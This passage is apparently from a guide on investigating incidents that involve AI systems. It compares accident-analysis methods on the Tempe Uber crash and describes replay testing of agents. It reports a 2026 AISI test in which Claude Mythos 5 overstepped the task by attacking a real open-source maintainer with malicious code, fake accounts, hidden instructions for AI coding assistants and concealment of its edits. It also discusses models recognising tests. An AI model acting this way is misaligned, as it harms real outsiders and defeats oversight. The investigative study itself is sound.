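| The patient's condition and test results before and after the dose | The dose, and not the illness, injured the patient |
| The full input to the assistant, including the patient's weight | The assistant made the error, and did not simply receive wrong data |
| The recommendation as it appeared on screen | The clinician had a fair chance to notice the error |
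| Model version, system prompt, sampling settings and tool results | A rerun shows how the original system would have behaved |
| Change logs from the vendor and the model provider | A particular update introduced the error |
| The clinician's actions, with times | The clinician skipped the check, and did not check and miss the error |
| The assistant's permissions | The order could not have gone through without the clinician's approval |
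| The dose limit's threshold and the history of its setting | The limit was off, and would have stopped this order if it had been on |
| Comparable orders, including harmless ones | The wrong dose raised the risk of harm by a stated amount |

Investigators can partly fill some gaps in the records with other evidence. If the hospital didn't record whether the clinician checked the dose, a confirmation two seconds after the recommendation appeared would suggest that she didn't. Other gaps matter only for certain questions. If the vendor has deleted its logs, the investigator may never learn why the assistant recommended the wrong dose. The hospital's own records may still be enough to show that the assistant recommended it, that the clinician confirmed the order and that the right dose would probably have left the patient unharmed.

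## Mapping contributing causes with accident and disaster investigation methods

Once the hospital's investigator has the records, she can draw a causal map, a diagram in which each box is a fact about the incident and each arrow shows that one fact helped cause another. She should draw it before calculating anything, because her figures can only cover factors she has thought of. The hospital table, for example, covers wrong doses, skipped checks and a missing dose limit, but not the fact that ward staff had been entering weights in pounds.

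Crash and disaster investigators have several methods for mapping contributing causes. The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is a good case for comparing them because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documented it almost second by second.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

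| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. At each change the software discarded her earlier positions, so it did not work out that she was crossing |
| 1.2 | The software recognised an imminent collision and held off braking for one second, in case of a false alarm |
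| About 1 | The operator looked up. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 0.2 | The software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel |

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands.

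### Testing every arrow

Why-Because Analysis applies the but-for test to each arrow on the map. Ladkin (2012), in *Root Cause Analysis*, whose group at Bielefeld University works on the method, gives roughly these steps:

1. List the relevant facts and choose the event to explain.
2. Find that event's immediate causes and apply the but-for test to each, keeping everything else as close as possible to what really happened.
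3. Do the same for the causes of those causes, working backwards.
4. Check whether the causes listed for each event are complete. In the version Sanders, in *Why-Because Analysis*, gives, the analyst asks whether the event had to happen once all of them were present.
5. Add missing facts until the checks pass, and label any assumptions.

The analyst doesn't have to test every pair of facts. According to *An Example of Why-Because Analysis*, which works through an air accident, the number of tests is usually two to ten times the number of facts.

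Suppose an analyst lists three causes of the Tempe collision: Herzberg was in the car's path, the software didn't brake in time, and the operator didn't either. Each passes the but-for test, but the list fails the completeness check because the Volvo's own emergency braking could still have prevented the collision. The analyst has to add that this system was switched off. A switched-off safeguard is easy to overlook because it leaves few traces. Volvo's module for recording emergency braking held no data on the crash because the braking system was off.

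The but-for test gives a misleading answer about the one-second delay. By the time the delay began, avoiding Herzberg already required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard unless that would prevent a collision. Removing only the delay would therefore not have led to hard braking, and if Uber had removed only this restriction, the delay would still have left just 0.2 seconds to brake. Removing both would have let the car start emergency braking 1.2 seconds before impact, which would have reduced its speed. This is close to overdetermination, because neither design choice seems to matter much when tested alone.

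Ladkin also notes that beginners find it hard to extract the right facts from a written account, and that nothing in the method prompts them to look for organisational causes. The method also shares the but-for test's difficulty with chance. Nobody can show that proper supervision of testing by Arizona would have prevented the crash, but lax supervision may well have raised the risk. An analyst can keep such factors on the map by using a different kind of arrow.

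### Sorting causes by level

AcciMap, which grew out of work by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, prompts the analyst to look beyond the people and machines at the scene. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes a standard layout with six levels and a ten-step procedure. The analyst:

- sets the scope, collects data and adapts the levels to the case
- lists the people and organisations involved and maps the flow of events
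- identifies contributing factors, places them on their levels and draws the links between them
- reviews the finished map and has subject experts check it.

The following table is a simplified AcciMap for Tempe. The last column is an addition, since an AcciMap doesn't normally show how good the evidence is.

| Level | Contributing cause | Evidence that it made a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Arizona required no application before testing, and federal regulators had set no safety standards for automated driving | Weak, because nobody knows what a review would have changed |
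| Company | Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and rarely checked the in-car video | Moderate, since a second person might have spotted Herzberg or discouraged phone use |
| Operator | She was looking away from the road | Strong, since an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding |
| Pedestrian | Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk, with methamphetamine in her blood | Certain for the crossing, but only possible for the drug |
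| Perception software | It never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly | Strong, since corrected software avoided her in a simulation |
| Disabled braking | Uber had switched off the Volvo's emergency braking | Strong, from simulations and a track test |
| Surroundings | Brickwork on the central median looked like a footpath | Unknown, because investigators couldn't establish how she reached the median |

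For an AI agent, the lower rows would include its system prompt, tools and permissions.

Uber ran the perception simulation itself, using software from six months after the crash. That version could anticipate pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber had made several other changes by the time it resumed testing. The result therefore supports the claim that the software was a cause, but it doesn't show which flaw mattered most.

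Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The car's braking system prevented a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was going slightly faster than 43 mph, the system's stated limit for pedestrian braking. But the British organisation Thatcham Research reproduced the crash on a track with a standard Volvo of the same model, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

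The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency, followed by Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lack of supervision. The driving software appears in this statement only as something the operator should have been monitoring. The NTSB reasoned that experimental software will fail, so the company testing it has to plan for failures. That makes sense for preventing crashes, but anyone who read only the official cause would miss most of the AI system's part in this crash.

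AcciMap's main weakness is vagueness. Ladkin points to a published map of a gas plant explosion in which "poor auditing" appears alongside a particular pump shutting down. Investigators would find it hard to derive a specific repair from a cause as broad as poor auditing, or to test whether that cause made a difference.

### Asking why each control failed

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system under control. The analyst draws a diagram of who was supposed to control what, and what feedback each of them received. For each controller, whether a person, an organisation or a piece of software, the analyst then records:

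- what it was responsible for
- what it did or failed to do
- what information it had, and whether its picture of the situation was wrong
- why its behaviour seemed reasonable at the time, or was what its designers intended.

The analyst finishes by looking for problems that affect several controllers, such as poor communication, and recommending changes. MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warn against "root cause seduction", the assumption that every accident has one root cause. People who assume this usually pick operator error or a technical fault, fix that, and then have the same accident again. *A CAST-Based Analysis of the Metro Accident*, which covers an accident set off by a rainstorm in Zhengzhou, China, similarly criticizes methods that treat accidents as chains of events.

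A CAST analyst studying the Tempe crash would notice missing feedback at several levels. The operator was expected to take over in an emergency, but the software did not alert her when it began delaying braking. Uber's supervisors had banned phone use and had a camera on every operator, but they usually watched the recordings only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, of whom they fired nine and retrained the rest. So they knew that some operators were ignoring the ban, but had no routine way of finding out how many.

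The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of the operator involved in the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, had never been reprimanded and had received a performance award. The NTSB regarded her inattention as a typical effect of monitoring dependable automation. In CAST, the analyst would ask why Uber gave one person that task with so little support. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a system that chimes when the operator looks away for several seconds.

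### Tracing exposure and earlier decisions

Disaster researchers often go back much further. Around 2010, an international group of them set up the Forensic Investigations of Disasters programme, or FORIN. Its premise is that an earthquake or flood becomes a disaster only when people are in its way and poorly protected. A FORIN investigation therefore covers:

1. the event that set off the disaster
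2. who and what was exposed to it, and how they came to be there
3. why some people were more vulnerable than others
4. the earlier decisions, institutions and economic pressures that produced this exposure and vulnerability.

Researchers may follow one place through time or compare it with similar places that came off better.

For Tempe, this approach draws attention to the road. The nearest crosswalks were 380 feet away in one direction and 2,700 feet in the other. The median had signs telling pedestrians not to cross, but it also had an X of red bricks that looked like a path. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that were hard to walk on, but the NTSB's statement of causes doesn't include the pathway.

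A FORIN researcher would also ask why people in Tempe were sharing a road with experimental software. In 2015, Arizona's governor issued an order allowing tests as long as someone inside or outside the car could direct its movement if necessary. Uber chose to test at up to 45 mph and did not restrict driving at night. Pedestrians on that road had no say in these decisions. In the hospital case, the researcher would ask which wards got the assistant first and whether their patients were unusually vulnerable to a wrong dose.

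Earlier decisions have causes too, and the further back a researcher traces them, the harder it is to show that any one cause made a difference to a particular injury.

### Asking how it could have been worse

After an accident, people usually imagine how it could have turned out better. Gordon Woo, a catastrophe modeller, recommends also looking for downward counterfactuals, in which the outcome is worse. The analyst takes a real event, even one that did little damage, and changes one plausible detail at a time, such as the timing, the location or whether a safeguard worked. Any change that leads to serious harm points to a danger that was not apparent from the actual outcome.

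Uber had material for this kind of analysis before Herzberg died. In 18 months, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while the software was driving. In most of them another vehicle hit the test car, but in one the test car hit a bent post leaning out of a bicycle lane. An analyst could have asked what would have happened if the post had been a cyclist. On the night of the crash, the operator had also driven the same stretch of road 23.5 minutes earlier and looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break, long enough for a car at the speed limit to cover a third of a mile.

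The hospital can do the same with wrong doses that harmed nobody. If the dose limit blocked an order, the analyst imagines the same order with the limit off. Imagining a worse outcome doesn't show how likely it is, and an analyst who changes enough details can imagine a catastrophe from any event. It is best to start with small changes and use ones that have occurred in other incidents.

### Whether investigators agree

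Two people can apply the same method to the same accident and produce different maps. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2024) measured this using the Tempe crash in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*. They trained 30 people with safety-related jobs in AcciMap, CAST and a newer method, AcciNet. Participants worked alone under exam conditions, spending an hour analysing the crash with each method, and repeated the exercise four weeks later. For all three methods, the analyses had only a weak to moderate positive correlation. Participants agreed with each other most when they used CAST.

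CAST's advantage may partly reflect how the researchers set up the test. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, participants using AcciMap had to sort 37 factors into eight levels and draw the links themselves. For CAST, they had 17 factors and a ready-made diagram of the controls. The comparison between participants also included only 10 of the 30 participants. The researchers supplied the factors, so the study tested whether people would arrange the same facts in the same way. Investigators who have to find the facts first would presumably differ more.

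Earlier studies suggest that analysts can find different causes in the same accident, even when they use the same method. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea. The causes overlapped by 65% between analysts using CAST and by 38% between those using AcciMap. Between the two methods, the overlap was as low as 8%. In a healthcare study, three teams used AcciMap on the same case and drew 15, 21 and 31 links. They agreed more about what happened on the front line than about the organisations behind it. A finding that "management" caused an incident may therefore depend more on who did the analysis than a finding about a particular order or click does.

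Even if analysts agreed on a map, it could still be wrong. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) compared practitioners' analyses with an expert analysis and concluded that none of the three methods they tested was accurate enough. The expert analysis was itself a judgement, so the comparison tested accuracy only indirectly.

Investigators also tend to find the kinds of causes their method directs them towards. Safety researchers call this "what you look for is what you find". Leveson (2004) argues that an investigator's model of accidents influences which data they collect and which factors they call causes. *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation* shows the effect in one road-rail accident in Bangladesh. CAST led to 36 recommendations, AcciMap to 24 and a method based on human perception and decisions to 10. A longer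 list isn't necessarily better, but the third method's recommendations all concerned the two lowest levels of the system, and none was for the government.

An AI specialist investigating the hospital might likewise concentrate on the model, and a nurse manager on staffing. It would help to have two people draw maps separately, using methods that tend to miss different causes, and compare them before discussing the case. For example, CAST can bring in causes from higher up the organisation, and Why-Because Analysis can test the links between causes. Simply merging the maps would be a mistake, because the result would include each person's false causes along with the true ones.

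### Fault trees and language models

A fault tree is a more mechanical way to draw causes. It puts the harm at the top and joins the events below it with AND gates, where every event is necessary, and OR gates, where any one is enough. Ladkin explains that engineers mainly use fault trees while designing a system, but that a tree drawn then can be very useful after an accident.

The hospital's tree needs branches for harm that occurs even when the clinician checks the dose and the limit is on, because the table shows that wrong doses did some harm in those cases. For example, the clinician might miss the error, or the dose might be wrong for this patient but below the limit. The obvious tree omits these cases because it has one AND gate, so a wrong dose harms a patient only if the clinician skips the check and the limit is off.

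Fault trees are also awkward for AI systems because each component has to be either working or failed. Ladkin criticises a standard engineering definition of failure as losing the ability to perform as required. Software that gives a wrong answer hasn't lost any ability. Since a language model's answers can also vary from run to run, a branch labelled "the assistant fails" leaves out most of what an investigator needs to know. A more useful branch would describe a specific error under specific conditions, such as misreading the weight when the record contains two units.

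In a four-week course project in 2024, Mylius tried to automate the search for possible causes by using language models to infer them from AI incident reports. The aim was to combine the results across many incidents. Models have improved greatly since then, and they can probably suggest factors that a tired investigator would miss. But a model can't recover a fact that is absent from the report. The operator in Tempe told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet's data and records from the streaming service contradicted her. Given only her interview, a language model could reasonably have named the tablet as a cause.

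Public reports of AI incidents rarely come with such records. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of these reports, hosts several classification schemes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database, and that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. One scheme labels every technical cause as "known" or "potential". Causes that a language model infers from a news story should be labelled "potential".

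### Magnitudes and where to stop

A causal map doesn't show how much each cause mattered. In the Tempe map, an arrow from the brick path would look the same as one from the perception software. Counting boxes doesn't help, because an analyst could double Uber's apparent share by splitting "poor oversight" into two boxes. The but-for test can't rank the causes either. An attentive operator, corrected software or the Volvo's own braking would each probably have prevented the crash, so all three factors pass. To estimate how much each cause mattered, an investigator needs reruns or data on how often harm occurs with and without each factor.

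The investigator also has to decide how far back to trace the causes. Uber said it had moved to one operator per car so that it could put more cars on the road. Someone could then ask why it wanted more cars, and continue into the economics of the industry. Ladkin defines a root cause as a cause with no earlier cause on the map, given the analyst's stopping rule. An investigator who stops at the operator will therefore find that the operator was the root cause.

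For this reason, investigators should write down the stopping rule before they start mapping, and the rule should suit the purpose. For prevention, a reasonable rule is to follow each branch until it reaches a decision that someone involved could have made differently, or until the evidence runs out. A branch that runs out of evidence should end in a box marked "unknown", so that readers don't mistake it for a root cause. Under this rule, the hospital's investigator would ask who switched off the dose limit, what problem they were trying to solve and why nobody noticed afterwards. She would include the ward's staffing if the hospital could have changed it, but leave out a national shortage of pharmacists.

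## Testing causes by re-running the incident

The hospital's investigator suspects that the assistant recommended more than twice the right dose because it read the patient's weight in pounds as kilograms. She can test this by replaying the software's part in the incident. In a replay, an investigator reruns a recorded incident from a chosen point with one thing changed and checks whether the outcome also changes.

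### How a replay works

1. Choose the point to resume from. It has to come before the factor under test could have had its effect.
2. Restore the state at that point, including the model version, everything the model had received, and the tools and other software.
3. Continue many times without changing anything, to find out how often the error recurs.
4. Change one thing and continue many times again.
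5. Compare how often the two sets of runs go wrong, with a margin of error for each.

The third step is necessary even though the investigator already has the original run, because that run is only one sample from a system that may answer differently next time. Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that the assistant repeats the wrong dose in 60 of 100 unaltered runs, but in 3 of 100 when the patient's record gives the weight in kilograms. The 95% intervals are about 50% to 69% and 1% to 8%, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. If she had done only ten unaltered runs and seen six wrong doses, the interval for those runs would have been 31% to 83%.

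The replay ends when the assistant's recommendation appears. The investigator can't rerun the clinician, who now knows what happened, or the patient, so she needs other evidence about them, such as harm rates on comparable orders. She also has to give the assistant copies or simulations of its tools so that the replay doesn't send real orders to the pharmacy.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, turns this procedure into software for AI agents. It treats an agent's run as a structural causal model. At each step the agent has a state (its instructions, its tools and everything so far), chooses an action and gets a result back. At the end, a scoring function rates the outcome. An investigator can make five kinds of change:

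| Change | What it would mean at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Redraw an action: the same model chooses again from the same state | Does the assistant misread the weight again? |
| Force an action | The investigator makes the assistant convert the weight correctly |
| Replace a tool's result | The patient's record returns the weight in kilograms |
| Edit the history | The system prompt gives the right unit |
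| Swap the model | The previous version takes over from this step |

Unlike other ways of re-running the incident, redrawing the model's output at a step changes only the random sampling. It shows how much the outcome depended on what the model happened to do at that step.

### Finding the decisive step

Shah's method looks for the step that caused a failure by going through the run one step at a time. For each step, it keeps all earlier steps as they were, redraws that step and lets the agent continue many times. If the agent now often avoids the failure, the step seems to matter.

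The trouble is that redrawing a step also redraws everything after it. Suppose the assistant took four steps, and only the second was ever in doubt:

| Step redrawn | Runs with the wrong dose, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1. Opens the patient's record | 60 |
| 2. Takes the weight to be in kilograms | 60 |
| 3. Calculates the dose | 100 |
| 4. Writes the recommendation | 100 |

Opening the record looks just as important as misreading the weight, but only because a run that restarts at step 1 gets another chance at step 2. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redrawing has an effect whose interval excludes zero. After that step, the outcome was settled. Here the rule correctly picks step 2.

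The rule has two weaknesses. The first is that its result depends on how many times the investigator re-runs the incident. If the assistant would catch its mistake during the calculation once in 100 tries, enough runs would reveal that small effect and move the "decisive" step to step 3. The investigator should therefore decide in advance how large an effect has to be to count.

The other weakness is more serious for incident work. Redrawing can only find errors that the model sometimes avoids. If the assistant misreads the weight every time, perhaps because the system prompt tells it that all weights are in kilograms, every row of the table will read 100 and the rule will find no decisive step. To find an error like this, the investigator has to change the record, the prompt or the model.

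Testing steps one at a time also fails when two steps cause a failure only together. Each step looks either fully responsible or irrelevant, depending on how the investigator treats the other, so Shah adds a Shapley calculation to divide responsibility between them. Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known causes, where it found the right step. That was a sensible first test, but it provides little evidence of how well the method would work on a real agent's run of a thousand steps.

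### The AISI incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated a much messier case in July 2026. It was testing how well seven AI models could attack simulated computer networks, where each agent had to find a hidden piece of data called the flag. AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse to measure the models' capabilities. Internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time but no longer is, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

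In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, describes how the worst run began. After its permitted attempts failed, Mythos 5 noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a site where developers share code. It searched GitHub for a project that the machine might be downloading and chose one whose developers were not involved in the test. It then submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who approves changes, into accepting it. It also planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. When someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity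 to look harmless.

The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped every run within about an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI listed several contributing causes besides the model's persistence. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people over the internet, and AISI had no system designed for monitoring the runs in real time. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed for the intended solution, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the behavior.

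The runs also affected each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse, and later agents found and used these. An ordinary margin of error for "9 of 43" assumes that the runs were independent, so it would be too narrow.

### Telling the model that its targets were real

Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", which suggests it may have attacked them because it took them for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a replay in which AISI's own researchers tested this explanation.

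On long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's work into a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers produced such a summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They edited the parts about the maintainer and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system supplied realistic responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet.

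They wrote 16 edits. Some removed misleading hints, and others added facts: the connection to the exercise was a coincidence of names, the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and the attack would affect real people and wouldn't lead to the flag. They ran the replay 25 times at each of nine levels, from no edits to all 16.

The attack rate stayed the same. With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared a further one in all 25 runs (95% interval: 87% to 100%). But when the researchers stopped the model and asked it directly, about four edits were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.

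They then added a section explicitly telling the model not to attack, which cut the number of runs with an attack from 25 to 3 (4% to 30%). It is alarming that the model ever attacked after being told not to, but the ban reduced attacks far more than all the information about the maintainer combined.

These results count heavily against the simple explanation, though they don't quite rule it out. Even with all 16 edits, the longer the attack went on, the more often Mythos 5 answered that the maintainer was simulated. The edits may have changed its answer only at first. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the drift, because an AI judge found that what the model saw during the attack pointed against a link to the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs and supported a link in only one. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model's conclusions depend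 partly on what would let it finish the task.

The replay shows little about how the attack started, because by the chosen point Mythos 5 had already created an account and posted a message with hidden instructions on the project's page. Every unedited run from there continued the attack, whereas only 9 of the 43 original runs had involved any action against real targets. By Shah's rule, the run was already committed, and the decisive step came earlier. The edits also concerned the maintainer and the value of attacking, not the misconfigured prompt, so the replays don't show how much difference a correct prompt would have made.

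### Anthropic's four misconfigured tests

Anthropic had found four similar incidents in its own testing, including the one in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The same outside partner had built all the tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it on. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were in scope.

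In July 2026, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, after replays and other tests, it withdrew that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. The table gives some of Anthropic's replay results for Mythos 5 and for an unreleased research model that had broken into other companies' systems.

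| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added stronger signs that the internet was real, just before the model settled on its plan | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but harmful actions stayed at about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added one line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
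| Mythos 5 | Reminded the model which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder came last, and in 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |
| Research model | Nothing, starting where it had recognised a real company and stopped | It stopped within 10 actions in only 5.5% of runs |
| Research model | Offered a way to give up if the task had become impossible, starting near the point where its target went offline | It gave up within four turns in every run |

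The 5.5% is a good argument for unaltered reruns. The original run, in which the research model recognised a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped, was a lucky one. From that transcript alone, a reader would naturally conclude that recognising a real victim was enough to stop the model. Recognition did make some difference, because the model never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one.

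Both investigations found that Mythos 5 carried on despite strong evidence that its targets were real, and that a blunt statement worked better. They differ on how blunt the statement had to be. In Anthropic's replay, one line about a live host was enough to stop the model from taking its original route. AISI's edited summary contained similar information, and the model attacked anyway. The most likely reason is that Anthropic put its line in the most recent tool result, before the model had committed to the upload, while AISI's edits were spread through a long summary in the middle of an attack. The scope reminder's fading effect fits this explanation, but the incidents also differed in other ways.

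Claude Opus 4.7, the model in another of the four incidents, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the attack rate dropped significantly. An investigator who had studied only Mythos 5 could have drawn the wrong conclusion about Opus 4.7, even though the two incidents look alike from outside.

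### The model or the set-up

AISI designed the test in which Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer, and Anthropic built the model, so each could blame the other and have evidence for it.

In the set-up, internet access was a but-for cause, since an agent without it could not have reached the maintainer. Anthropic also believes that its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The missing ban mattered too, given the drop from 25 runs to 3. Safeguards probably also mattered, since Anthropic found that those on its released model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

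On the side of the model, AISI's researchers swapped other models into the same replay. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in any of its 225 runs. They also put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of a similar kind and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
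| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Constantin reports that Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident pointed the same way, with newer models starting the attack far less often.

So the model and the set-up were both causes. As with the hospital's three factors, changing either could have prevented most or all of the harm. AISI can't reduce its own part by showing how badly Mythos 5 behaved, nor can Anthropic reduce the model's part by pointing to the open internet connection.

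A model that scored zero in the table may still be unsafe. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task, so GPT-5.5 might well attack where attacking is easier.

### Models that recognise a simulation

Investigators have to replay a dangerous incident in a simulation, and the model may notice. If it concludes that nothing is real, it may attack because it expects no harm, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. If it concludes that it is being tested, it may hold back and look safer than it is.

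Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust what its behaviour implied about a real network. In 89% of runs across their wider set of scenarios, it wrote in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated. They still reported its 32% attack rate in those scenarios, on the grounds that the attacks broke the rules of the task either way, but that rate is weak evidence of what GPT-6 Astra would do to a real maintainer.

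The second problem affects the comparison between Mythos 5 and its successors. In the wider scenarios, Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models mentioned one much more often and attacked less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better detection of tests. This uncertainty weakens the evidence that using a newer model would have prevented the incident, and running the same simulation more times can't resolve it.

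The figures for Mythos 5 itself are more trustworthy, because only 9% of its replays included written reasoning about whether the tool results were simulated. The model may have considered this in more replays, though, since models' written reasoning often leaves things out.

### Checking the replay against the original

Before relying on a replay, an investigator should check that it reproduces the original run when nothing has changed. In Pakhomov and Nijkamp's snapshot experiment, restored copies of a test environment often diverged from the live run because the snapshots did not include the random number generator's position.

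Investigators have to compare replays with the original run, because replays can agree with each other and still be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp made five copies of each snapshot and started them with the same random seed. The five copies agreed in all 24 states tested, including those where all five were wrong. Comparing only the final results would also have missed the problem, because they never differed. In a second test environment, restoring the database files had no effect at first because the program kept using a copy already in memory, and it gave no error message.

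Incidents involving hosted models are even harder to re-run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same seed to a model on another company's servers, and none of the four pairs of calls they could compare matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. Four comparisons is a tiny sample, but Shah gives a reason to expect similar mismatches with other hosted models. The arithmetic inside a hosted model can vary with how many other requests the server is processing, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

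To find out what would have happened in this particular run with one thing changed, the investigator needs an exact replay, with the same random draws. To find out how often the error happens in this situation, she only needs replays that go wrong about as often as the original system would have. If the assistant runs on a vendor's servers, she can probably only find out how often the error happens, and a single recorded run gives her little to check that rate against. Records of the assistant's answers to similar orders from the same week would help.

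By this standard the published replays are incomplete. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the replay methods they reviewed, including Shah's, comes with a report of how closely its replays matched the original. AISI's replays also did not start from the original state. The software's original summary described the maintainer with words such as "persona" and "sim", and the researchers replaced these words even in the version they counted as having no edits. In this case the change strengthens their main finding, because Mythos 5 continued the attack without the misleading words.

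### Reading transcripts instead

Replays take a lot of resources, so most people who study agents' failures read the transcript, or have a language model read it, and name the step that went wrong. In Shah's example of how this fails, a customer-service agent receives a message with hidden instructions to issue a refund, looks up the order, decides to pay and then pays. The payment only carried out a decision from the step before, but it looks like the error.

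In 2025, the best automated method identified the right step only about 14% of the time on Who&When, a benchmark of failures by AI agents. Models have improved a great deal since, so that figure doesn't describe current ones. But a transcript records only one course of events, and reading it more skillfully doesn't change that. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention a catalogue of failures, drawn from 150 runs, whose creators noticed that agents often failed to verify their work in successful runs too. Someone who read only a failed run could easily call the missing check the cause.

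Some methods define the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome, but use a language model to guess which step that was without correcting any. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper in which researchers restored a working state partway through a run and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

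Who&When Pro, a successor benchmark from July 2026, is a better test of transcript readers. It replayed runs up to a chosen step, inserted one error and let the agent continue, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. This avoids arguments about which step was to blame, but a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. Each run has only one planted error, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can analyse an incident like the hospital's, where several causes interacted.

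Reading the transcript is still useful for deciding which steps to replay. The research model's run had more than 1,300 actions, and testing each one 100 times would take over 130,000 continuations. A language model could suggest, in minutes, the ten steps most likely to have contributed to the incident. The investigator should also replay a few steps it didn't suggest, since otherwise she won't find out what it tends to miss.

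## Estimating how far the AI system raised the probability of harm

The hospital's investigator can't observe what would have happened to the same patient without the wrong dose. To estimate how much a wrong dose raises the chance of injury, she has to compare how often harm occurs among patients who receive one and patients who don't. Climate scientists have a similar problem because they can observe only one Earth. They have spent two decades developing ways to estimate how human emissions affect particular heatwaves and floods.

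### Two simulated worlds

In January 2003, as the Thames rose towards the home of Myles Allen, a climate scientist in Oxford, a spokesperson for the UK's weather service said on the radio that it was impossible to attribute that particular flood to past greenhouse gas emissions. Allen wrote an article for the journal *Nature* asking whether it would always be impossible. That summer was the hottest on record in central and western Europe, and the heat killed an estimated 20,000 people.

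Allen and two colleagues published the first formal attribution study of a weather event in 2004. Tandon (2024), in *Q&A*, a guide to the field on the website Carbon Brief, describes what they did:

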